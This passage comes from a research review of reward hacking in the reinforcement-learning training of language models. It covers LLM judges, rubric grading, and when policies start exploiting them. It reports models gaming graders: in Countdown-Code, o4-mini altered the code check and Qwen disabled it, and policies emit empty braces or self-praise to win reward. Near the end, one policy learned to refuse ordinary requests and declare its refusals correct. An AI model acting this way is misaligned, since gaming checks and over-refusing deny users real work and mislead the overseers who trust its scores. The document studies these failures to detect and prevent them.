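Exposure may also explain why Huang and colleagues' policy exploited the fine-tuned judge but not the original one. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the original judge accepted an opening brace on 13% of problems and the fine-tuned judge accepted it on 63%. For "Thought process:", the rates were 37% and 61%. With the original judge, only one of the three starting policies had a pattern with an exposure of 1.92 or more, and that was the policy that went on to exploit it.

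#### Two patterns at a time

In the main runs, bad examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than a developer would plausibly overlook. Lyu and colleagues therefore also made policies with only two seeded patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the data in total. In each pair, one pattern had the higher propensity and the other the higher false-positive rate. The researchers recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one run for each of the three pairs.

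| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claims that a careful analysis found the answer correct | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | 60 |
| | Claims that theorems prove the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Opening brace | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claims that theorems prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | 60 |
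| | Imitates a system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | never |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all three pairs, and did so again when the researchers repeated each run with a new starting policy. The false-positive rate alone would have given the wrong prediction for the first two pairs, and propensity alone for the third. But the higher exposure was always at least twice the lower one, so these runs don't show how well the method works when two patterns have similar exposures.

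### How soon exploitation starts

Across the 12 main runs, exploitation began at a step roughly equal to 280 divided by the exposure. By this formula, exploitation would begin at about step 40 for the pattern with an exposure of 6.5 and at about step 400 for the one with 0.7, which is longer than the runs lasted. This relationship suggests that exploitation starts once a policy has collected a few hundred rewards for a pattern. In the main runs, policies had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for each exploited pattern before exploitation began. In the two-pattern runs, exploitation began earlier than the formula predicts, at 62% to 73% of the expected step.

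These numbers are specific to one training set-up. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments that trained Llama 3.2 1B to write stories about an ancient forest, with a secret bonus for using a particular word. A simple program detected the word, so using it always earned the bonus, and only the word's starting frequency varied.

| Word with a secret bonus | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
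|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

With a batch size of 128, "copper" would have earned about 0.4 bonuses per step at first, far below 1.92, yet it took over within 45 steps. One likely reason is that Prime Intellect's learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model, was 100 times as high. The company concludes that rarity delays an exploit but doesn't prevent it. Its data show this for words as rare as 1 in 600 stories, but the natural patterns in Lyu and colleagues' policy are much rarer.

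Propensity also predicts timing poorly when other settings change. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with flaws in the automatic grading. A policy that exploited the grader more often before training could take longer to reach the point where half its answers were exploits. With the same starting policy, the timing also varied with the learning rate, and the policy reached that point sooner when it gave more answers per prompt or when the prompts went from easy to hard.

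This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who kept the training settings fixed and compared patterns within a run. But Deng and colleagues' results mean that a developer can't assume the timing in one set-up will hold in another. Their alternative is a simulator that learns from a few small training runs how rewards change the frequency of each kind of behaviour. It predicted the median onset in new set-ups with an average error of 11%, while estimates from five real runs of the same set-up were off by 24%.

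### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs with the same judge and starting policy, where one run in each pair used easy prompts and the other used hard ones. In seven pairs the policy exploited the judge only in the run with hard prompts, and in the other five it exploited the judge in neither run. Patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on easy prompts.

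The judges weren't more lenient on hard problems. They accepted 14.7% of the seeded patterns on both sets. The difference comes from how GRPO converts a reward into an advantage. In a group of eight, where q is the share of answers that the judge accepts, an accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard prompts and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. With the sample standard deviation, the advantage formula from the first section gives an accepted answer an advantage of √(5.6 / 1.6), or about 1.87, at an acceptance rate of q = 0.20, and √(2.52 / 5.12), or about 0.70, at q = 0.64. An accepted exploit on a hard prompt therefore pushes the policy about 2.7 times as hard as one on an easy prompt.

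The full effect is larger, because the judge also rejects a pattern some of the time, and a rejected answer has a negative advantage. On average, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the group's other answers. On a hard prompt, where the judge accepts 20% of all answers, writing a brace that it accepts 63% of the time is much better than trying to solve the problem. On an easy prompt, where the judge accepts 64% of answers, the brace is no better than trying to solve the problem, so training does not favour it. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time still gains on easy prompts, but only about a third as much as on hard ones. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied each pattern's propensity by this average advantage, the chance that an exploited pattern scored higher than an unexploited one rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

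The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the gap in acceptance rates. However, the gap remained when the researchers looked only at problems from a single source.

Prime Intellect found that very easy tasks can also lead a policy to exploit a reward sooner. The policy had to write short texts that followed formatting rules, and it received a secret bonus for using the word "silver". When it had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never managed, the word appeared in half the texts after 38 steps. This took 47 steps when the only rule that counted was an easy one the policy always satisfied, and 58 to 77 steps when the policy could improve its score gradually.

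The results differ because one exploit replaces the answer and the other adds to it. A policy that outputs a lone brace gives no solution, so on an easy prompt it loses a reward that it would probably have earned by solving the problem. A policy can add "silver" to an answer that already has full marks, and if every answer in the group has full marks, the bonus for "silver" alone determines the advantages. Easy prompts therefore protect against answers without content, but probably not against biases toward style or wording.

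### Later takeovers and blocked patterns

Exposure describes the policy before training and predicts only which pattern the policy will exploit first. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy later began to exploit a second pattern, which the judge accepted more often than the first in every case. In the run in the table above that began with the opening brace, the policy started to exploit "Thought process:" ten steps later and had replaced the brace with it by step 300.

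GRPO's comparison within groups explains this too. Once most answers in a group are braces and correct solutions are rare, the group's mean reward is close to the judge's acceptance rate for braces, about 69%, so a brace scores only about average. "Thought process:", which the judge accepts 86% of the time, scores above average and spreads. The claim about theorems in the first pair, which the judge accepted 90% of the time, would have spread in the same way, but the policy in that run had stopped writing it before this could happen.

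A pattern's exposure matters most at the start of training, and its false-positive rate matters more as training continues. A developer who stops a run at the first sign of exploitation may therefore miss the judge's worst flaw. The patterns that took over later in the two-pattern runs had starting exposures of only 0.9 to 1.5, so a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 can still take over once another pattern has made that easier.

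Lyu and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer blocks a known flaw. They repeated four runs on hard prompts and had a program reject every answer that fitted one chosen pattern. In two of them, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. The policy had first exploited a different pattern in the original runs, and it exploited that pattern again.

In the other two runs, they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. With one judge, it was the pattern with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. The other judge accepted the predicted pattern on only 30% of problems, barely more than the 26% it accepted among the policy's ordinary answers, so the policy exploited the pattern ranked third by exposure. Four runs are few, and the seeded policies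 had plenty of alternatives. But if a policy can exploit several of a judge's flaws, blocking them one at a time will mostly change which one it exploits.

### Policies that nobody seeded

The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers seeded the patterns themselves. The unseeded control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The study covers one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and patterns that were already known. The 12 runs with exploitation started from three fine-tuned policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. A larger policy might find a flaw that isn't on any list, and researchers can't calculate exposure for a pattern they haven't thought of.

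Ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally make a model more likely to cheat, though. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions to number puzzles. The task included a code file that checked the result, and o4-mini sometimes altered the check when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept every solution that passed, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of the remaining training examples were cheats.

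They then fine-tuned models on these examples and trained them with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B hadn't exploited the check when trained without the examples, but after fine-tuning on them, its cheating rose during reinforcement learning from almost none to 96% of puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B resisted even after fine-tuning. Smaller models exploited the check sooner when a higher share of the examples were cheats. The grader here was a program, but the same could happen with a judge if a developer trains a policy on another model's text and keeps whatever the judge accepts.

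Of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without the fine-tuning step, two still learned to exploit the check. The fine-tuning data did affect how models exploited it. Qwen2.5-7B disabled the check, as o4-mini had done, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no examples of cheating, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

Measuring a low propensity is also difficult. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 sampled answers, its exposure in Lyu and colleagues' set-up is at most about 0.19. That bound is good enough for a run of 300 steps but less reassuring for a much longer one. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tests a way to estimate rarer behaviour. The researchers gave a model the first words of a line of reasoning that leads to an exploit, measured how often an exploit followed, and weighted the result by how likely the model was to write those words itself.

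Early estimates were hundreds to a hundred thousand times too low, largely because most early exploits involved no reasoning about exploits and looked like accidents. The trend in the estimates was more useful, and correctly separated the exploits that later became common from those that didn't. But this was an easy test, since it mostly required distinguishing a model fine-tuned on exploits from models fine-tuned on other data. It also didn't involve reinforcement learning.

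### CHERRL, a judge with a known bias

A policy that writes only a brace is obviously failing. It is much harder to notice when a policy gains reward by adding something to a real answer, because the answers may be improving at the same time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL to separate the two. They treat a rubric judge's score as a sum:

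score = quality + bias + noise

Exploitation means the average bias term rises while quality stays level or falls. Nobody can observe these terms separately with a normal judge, so CHERRL constructs them separately. One judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scores the answer against a rubric from 0 to 1. A second copy of the same model only checks whether the answer has a certain feature, and the program adds 0.5 to the score if it does. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learns from the total, while the researchers also track the score without the bonus.

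That "clean" score still comes from a judge with its own biases. Two of the researchers graded a sample of the same answers, and the judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.095 on average.

Wang and colleagues tested four features (certain words or phrases, a friendly closing, self-praise and a fixed layout) on two tasks, instruction following and medical questions. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. They counted exploitation as starting at the step where both the bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had clearly risen. They tried 12 definitions of "clearly" and used the most common result.

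| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Friendly closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Certain phrases | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature tends to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps:

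odds ratio = odds of the feature among successful answers / odds of the feature among the others

An answer counts as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. Suppose 10 of 100 successful answers and 17 of 100 unsuccessful ones contain self-praise. The odds are 10/90 and 17/83, so the odds ratio is 0.54. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups.

Within each task, the policy took longer to adopt features with a lower odds ratio. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often accompanies good answers, training on the task reinforces it as a side effect. Training would discourage a feature that accompanies bad answers, so that feature would spread more slowly.

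The policy never exploited the bonus in the two remaining combinations, friendly closings in instruction following and a fixed layout in medical answers. Wang and colleagues think these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover in the time available.

Once a policy began exploiting a feature, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40 percentage points over the next 100 steps. The fixed layout spread more slowly. Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66% of attempts when asked for it directly, compared with 95% or more for the other features. A larger bonus didn't make the layout spread faster, so the limit was probably the model's ability to produce it.

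#### Losses on the task itself

Wang and colleagues then tested the trained policies on a benchmark for each task, IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions.

| Policy | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words or phrases | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for a fixed layout | 27.3 | no exploitation |
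| Bonus for a friendly closing | no exploitation | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Every policy that exploited the bonus did worse than the policy trained without it. On IFBench, they all fell below the untrained model. On HealthBench, two of the three kept a small part of the normal improvement. The policies that learned self-praise were the last to start exploiting and lost the most, so a flaw that policies exploit late can still be harmful.

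On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where another judge compares pairs of answers, scores fell much less, and some rose. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge favors some of the same features.

### Frequency or association with good answers

Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that a flaw is easy to find if the policy often produces it and the judge often accepts it. According to Wang and colleagues, a flaw is easy to find if it tends to accompany good answers. The explanations differ partly because the two groups studied different flaws. An answer that consists of a brace is always wrong, as is any other empty answer, so association with good answers can't explain why the policy finds one before another. In CHERRL, every feature earns the same bonus, so differences in how much the judge rewards a feature can't explain when the policy starts to exploit it.

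The evidence for the odds ratio is weaker. It rests on six runs, and Wang and colleagues calculated the ratio from the first 60 steps of training, just before the earliest exploitation began. When they used only the first 30 steps, the ratio was higher for the fixed layout in instruction following (1.01) than for the phrases in medical answers (0.78), yet exploitation of the phrases began at step 91 and of the layout at step 301. When they varied the bonus for these two features, the layout again had the higher ratio at the largest bonus (0.95 against 0.87) but the later onset (step 262 against step 70). The ratio may help to rank features within one task, but it doesn't predict timing across tasks.

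The size of the bonus also makes it doubtful that the odds ratio is the main cause. With a ratio of 0.53, the success rate might be 26% for answers with self-praise and 40% for those without. That could lower the average clean score by perhaps 0.1, while the bonus adds 0.5. Self-praise would still raise the reward substantially from the first step, so the lower success rate alone can't easily explain a delay of 400 steps.

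A more likely reason is that some features were rarer to begin with. Wang and colleagues compare the onset with the odds ratio, not with each feature's starting frequency, although they use rarity to explain the two runs without exploitation. Prime Intellect's secret-word experiment shows that starting frequency strongly affects timing for this kind of bonus too.

The two accounts are compatible, since GRPO amplifies an answer according to how often it appears and how far its reward exceeds the group's average. The judge's leniency, the difficulty of the prompt and any link with good answers all affect that margin. Moya and colleagues' theory is also consistent with both accounts. It splits the growth of accepted wrong answers, relative to correct ones, into two parts. The first gets stronger as wrong answers make up more of what the judge accepts, which favours flaws with a high exposure.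 The second depends on how learning to give correct answers affects the exploit. It is positive when that learning also makes the exploit more likely, much as Wang and colleagues suggest for features that accompany good answers, and negative when it makes the exploit less likely.

To separate the two effects, researchers would need training runs in which features start out equally common but differ in how strongly they correlate with good answers. They could use CHERRL for this if they first adjusted the features' frequencies by fine-tuning, as Lyu and colleagues did.

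## Rubric judges under training pressure

In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues deliberately gave the judge a known bias. An ordinary rubric judge makes unplanned errors, and the rubric itself can be faulty. Mahmoud and colleagues study these two problems separately. In the first, the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. In the second, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric omits something that matters.

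### Credit for criteria that are not met

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. In each domain, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, keeping all other settings the same.

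The reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel graded the same answers as the training judge, with the same rubrics and instructions, so any difference between the two rewards comes from the judges.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the policy answer 300 test prompts. They then looked at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge marked as met now but had not marked as met 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that all three panel members reject:

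exploitation rate = Σ (w × N × J) / Σ (w × N)

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt. Here w is the criterion's weight, N is 1 if the judge newly credits the criterion and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise. If the judge newly credits four criteria with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the panel rejects the one with weight 3 and one with weight 1, the rate is 4/10, or 40%.

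| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The policies trained with the weak judge improved at first. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same policy's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 and still scored 31.6 at step 450. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate under the weak judge again started near 39% and rose by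 about 25 points.

The exploitation rate covers only new credits, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the reward is undeserved. Suppose the judge credits 8 of 100 equally weighted criteria that it had rejected at the previous check, and 5 of those credits are mistaken. The rate is 5/8, or 63%, although the new mistakes affect only 5% of the criteria.

The rate could also rise without more exploitation. Once a policy reliably meets the easy criteria, new credits come only from harder ones, where the judge is probably wrong more often. This may explain part of the increase under the weak judge, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since the rate didn't rise under the strong judge and the HealthBench score fell only under the weak one.

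In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) found a similar divergence with a newer training judge. They trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, then scored the results with a panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With both judges, the training reward rose while the panel's score fell. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports medical and science policies that learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers.

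### Three types of error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three types. The examples in the table are invented and concern a question about treating a minor burn.

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that the judge credits |
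|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a requirement counts as the whole | 36.0% | Says to cool the burn with water and take off nearby jewellery | Says only to cool the burn with water |
| Something unstated counts as stated | 34.6% | Warns against putting ice on the burn | Recommends cool water and never mentions ice |
| A loose match counts as an exact one | 29.4% | Says to see a doctor if the burn is larger than the person's hand | Says to see a doctor if the burn is serious |

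The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. A stronger judge therefore seems to make fewer errors of the same types. A weakness of this classification is that GPT-5.4 explained the verdicts of a panel it belonged to, and a smaller model from the same company assigned the categories.

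Fan and Yoon tested more directly whether a judge's credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers from training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything a particular criterion required, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and left the required content, the judges still credited 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore reduced credit more than deleting general statements did, but much less than it should have. Some of the remaining credits may be legitimate if GPT-5.5 missed part of the required content.

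In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy's answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. Another answer in the same GRPO group that asks for the location scores no higher on this criterion, and it gets a lower advantage if the vaguer answer earns one more credit elsewhere.

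### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three leading models on every criterion at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. At each check, the policy writes ten answers per prompt with the rubric included in its instructions. A program then calculates how probable the same policy finds each answer with the rubric and without it:

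gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy has become more likely to write, without the rubric, what it would write with it.

This works because a policy that can read the criteria meets many more of them. With the rubric in its instructions, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel in medicine, twice the highest score the weak-judge run reached without it. Answers written with the rubric stayed good throughout training, so they are a fairly stable target. The policy moves toward that target as it learns to meet the criteria, but presumably not when it learns tricks that satisfy only the judge.

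Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The training reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so under the weak judge it did not reveal the decline in the panel's reward. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward fell by only about 0.02 after its peak, so stopping at the right time would have helped only modestly.

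The gap measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric's criteria, so it can't show whether the rubric is faulty. In the strong-judge runs, it kept improving even though, as described below, judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers.

### How far to trust the panel

The exploitation rate uses the panel as the standard, but the panel also consists of language-model judges. Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against medical and science experts on about 3,200 criterion verdicts in each domain. They report macro-F1, which averages a score for "met" verdicts and a score for "not met" verdicts, each combining precision and recall. A perfect match scores 100.

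| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Single panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Unanimous rejection by the panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

This is about how well experts agree with each other on similar work. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, agreement between two experts marking the same rubric criteria was 81.3 by macro-F1 and 0.59 by kappa.

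However, the strong training judge, gpt-oss-120b, matched the experts as well as the panel did, so these figures give little reason to trust the panel when it rejects a credit from that judge. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may be the panel's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates a conservative lower bound because all three members must reject a credit. That holds if the members err independently, but if all three interpret a criterion differently from experts, their shared mistakes would inflate the rate.

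The experts also graded answers from older GPT-4 models that were not trained against these judges, so the panel may agree with experts less closely on answers from a policy trained against it.

The comparison between the two judges is more reliable than the individual rates. The same panel graded both sets of runs, so a constant error in its grading can't explain why the rate rose under one judge and stayed level under the other. The difference could still arise if the panel graded longer answers more strictly, because answers grew more under the weak judge. But the HealthBench scores, which came from a different judge with different rubrics, fell late in training only under the weak judge. Some doubt remains because Mahmoud and colleagues made only one run for each combination of judge and domain.

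Human graders can provide a firmer standard when the criteria are concrete. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, had two investment bankers judge 2,464 criteria on spreadsheets, presentations and other files that AI agents had produced. Many of the criteria were concrete, such as whether a figure matched its source. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.82, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. A language-model judge that could open the files and run calculations reached an F1 of 0.86 at finding unmet criteria.

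### When the rubric omits what matters

Even a perfect judge would be a poor reward if the rubric were incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the medical policy trained using the strong judge on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without a rubric. The next table gives the panel's average ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

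| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what each one checks. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the answer to be free of errors or other faults. For example, a criterion may require an answer to say that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. An answer that says this earns the credit, and adding five false statements may not lower its score.

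The policy's behaviour fits this explanation. During training, its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The weighted share of inclusion criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, perhaps because a disclaimer is easy to add to almost any medical answer.

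Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance, so they can't show that the balance caused the decline. When they followed the same prompts through training, answers that met more inclusion criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect hardly changed with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so longer answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they make more claims.

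The size of the reversal also depends on how the comparison is set up. When judging without a rubric, the judges had instructions to favor conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. On HealthBench prompts, the average overall rating fell by only 0.24. The judges preferred the untrained model by majority vote on 57% of the prompts where neither comparison was a tie, compared with 82% on the original prompts. HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to faults (22.5%), which fits the explanation, although the policy tested on these prompts had trained on the other rubrics.

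#### Testing the cause

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a different explanation by changing the reward. Most rubric rewards add up credit for separate criteria, so a policy can make up for a missing decision with minor points. If a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, leaving out an emergency referral lowers the reward by 5% of the maximum, while reminders to rest and to drink water together add 10%.

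The researchers first edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a scale from 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics, and its score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. They also measured what they call appropriateness, using separate criteria from physicians that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. All figures for trained policies in the table are averages over three runs.

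| Reward used in training | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 |
| Sum of separate criteria, with half the length limit | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group is met | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score | 36.7 |
| Sum of separate criteria, plus one on answering what the user asked | 34.2 |

Changing only how the criteria combine recovered about a third of the loss, so missing criteria can't fully explain it. Adding one missing criterion recovered nearly as much, which suggests that omissions matter too. But that criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check, so some of the gain was to be expected. Combining the added criterion with an overall score raised appropriateness to 44.1, still well below the untrained model's score. Halving the length limit made answers 42%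 shorter but barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the decline.

The reversal does not always occur. Two judges also compared answers without a rubric in four domains. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model's answer, excluding ties and pairs where swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
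| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

On writing tasks, both judges, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Luna, almost always preferred the trained policy. On science tasks, they reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same answers, apparently because DeepSeek gave more credit for completeness and GPT-5.6 Luna penalized the extra material more. Whether training made the science answers worse depends on how much a reader values completeness and how much they mind the extra material.

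Human experts could help settle this by comparing the trained and untrained answers, but neither study had them do so. The physicians' criteria come closest to a human standard, but a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied them. Its verdicts on such criteria matched physicians' verdicts with an F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Appropriateness fell by 28 points when DeepSeek scored the answers, but by only 8 when a judge related to the training judge scored them.

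### Generated rubrics that reward a false answer

Developers who need thousands of rubrics usually have a language model write them, and these rubrics can omit simple checks. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a generated rubric awards full marks to an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia.

A generated rubric can also require something false. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks that each supply a few documents and ask for a firm conclusion the documents don't support, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents report no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%" on the grounds that no trials existed, which confuses a lack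 of evidence with evidence of no effect. The judge followed the rubric and gave an answer of 0.0% a score of 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

To measure how often this happens, Qin and colleagues had 11 models write rubrics from the question and documents alone. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer intended to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded that answer and a prepared honest one. Claude Opus 5 also checked its own answer against a list of permitted and prohibited claims that the rubric writers had not seen. A rubric failed if that answer broke these rules and scored at least as high as the honest one.

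On 150 tasks, the failure rate ranged from 8% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. It ranged from 36% to 98% on 45 hard tasks, which Qin and colleagues chose because rubrics from at least two of three models had already failed on them. Rubrics made directly from the lists of permitted and prohibited claims never failed on these 45 tasks, so a good rubric was possible, although the same lists also determined what counted as a violation. Asking the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the failure rates of the three models tested from 36–67% to 22–49%.

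These rates depend heavily on the model that does the final check. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, the failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so it is unclear which rate is most accurate.

The test also assumes an opponent that reads the rubric and tries to beat it, whereas a policy in training normally sees only the prompt. In a small experiment without an opponent, Claude Sonnet wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 hard tasks, and the judge used a generated rubric to pick the best one. The judge never picked a dishonest answer on the 13 tasks that had at least one honest answer. All the answers to the other five tasks were dishonest.

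Qin and colleagues did not train a policy on these rubrics. Choosing the best of five answers applies far less pressure than hundreds of training updates, so the experiment can't show whether a policy would learn to make unsupported claims. Tasks where no sampled answer is honest look the most dangerous for training, because GRPO can then only reinforce some dishonest answers over others.

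## Judges that reason before scoring

In fixed tests, judges that write out their reasoning before scoring are usually more accurate than judges that score at once, although reasoning removes only some of the biases described earlier. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Qwen3 models with only 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It was less clear whether reasoning also protects a judge from exploitation when its scores serve as the reward. In March 2025, *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* still listed this as a direction for future research.

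Liu and colleagues tested this a year later. Policies trained against reasoning judges earned increasingly high scores from a stronger judge, while policies trained against judges without reasoning did not. But one of the high-scoring policies had learned to refuse ordinary requests and declare its refusals correct.

### Similar agreement, different outcomes

The experiment follows a design by Gao and colleagues in which a strong model, here gpt-oss-120b, replaces human opinion as the reference judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to give the same scores from about 164,000 of these examples. Judges without reasoning learned only the scores. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well (distillation), then trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for scores close to the reference judge's.

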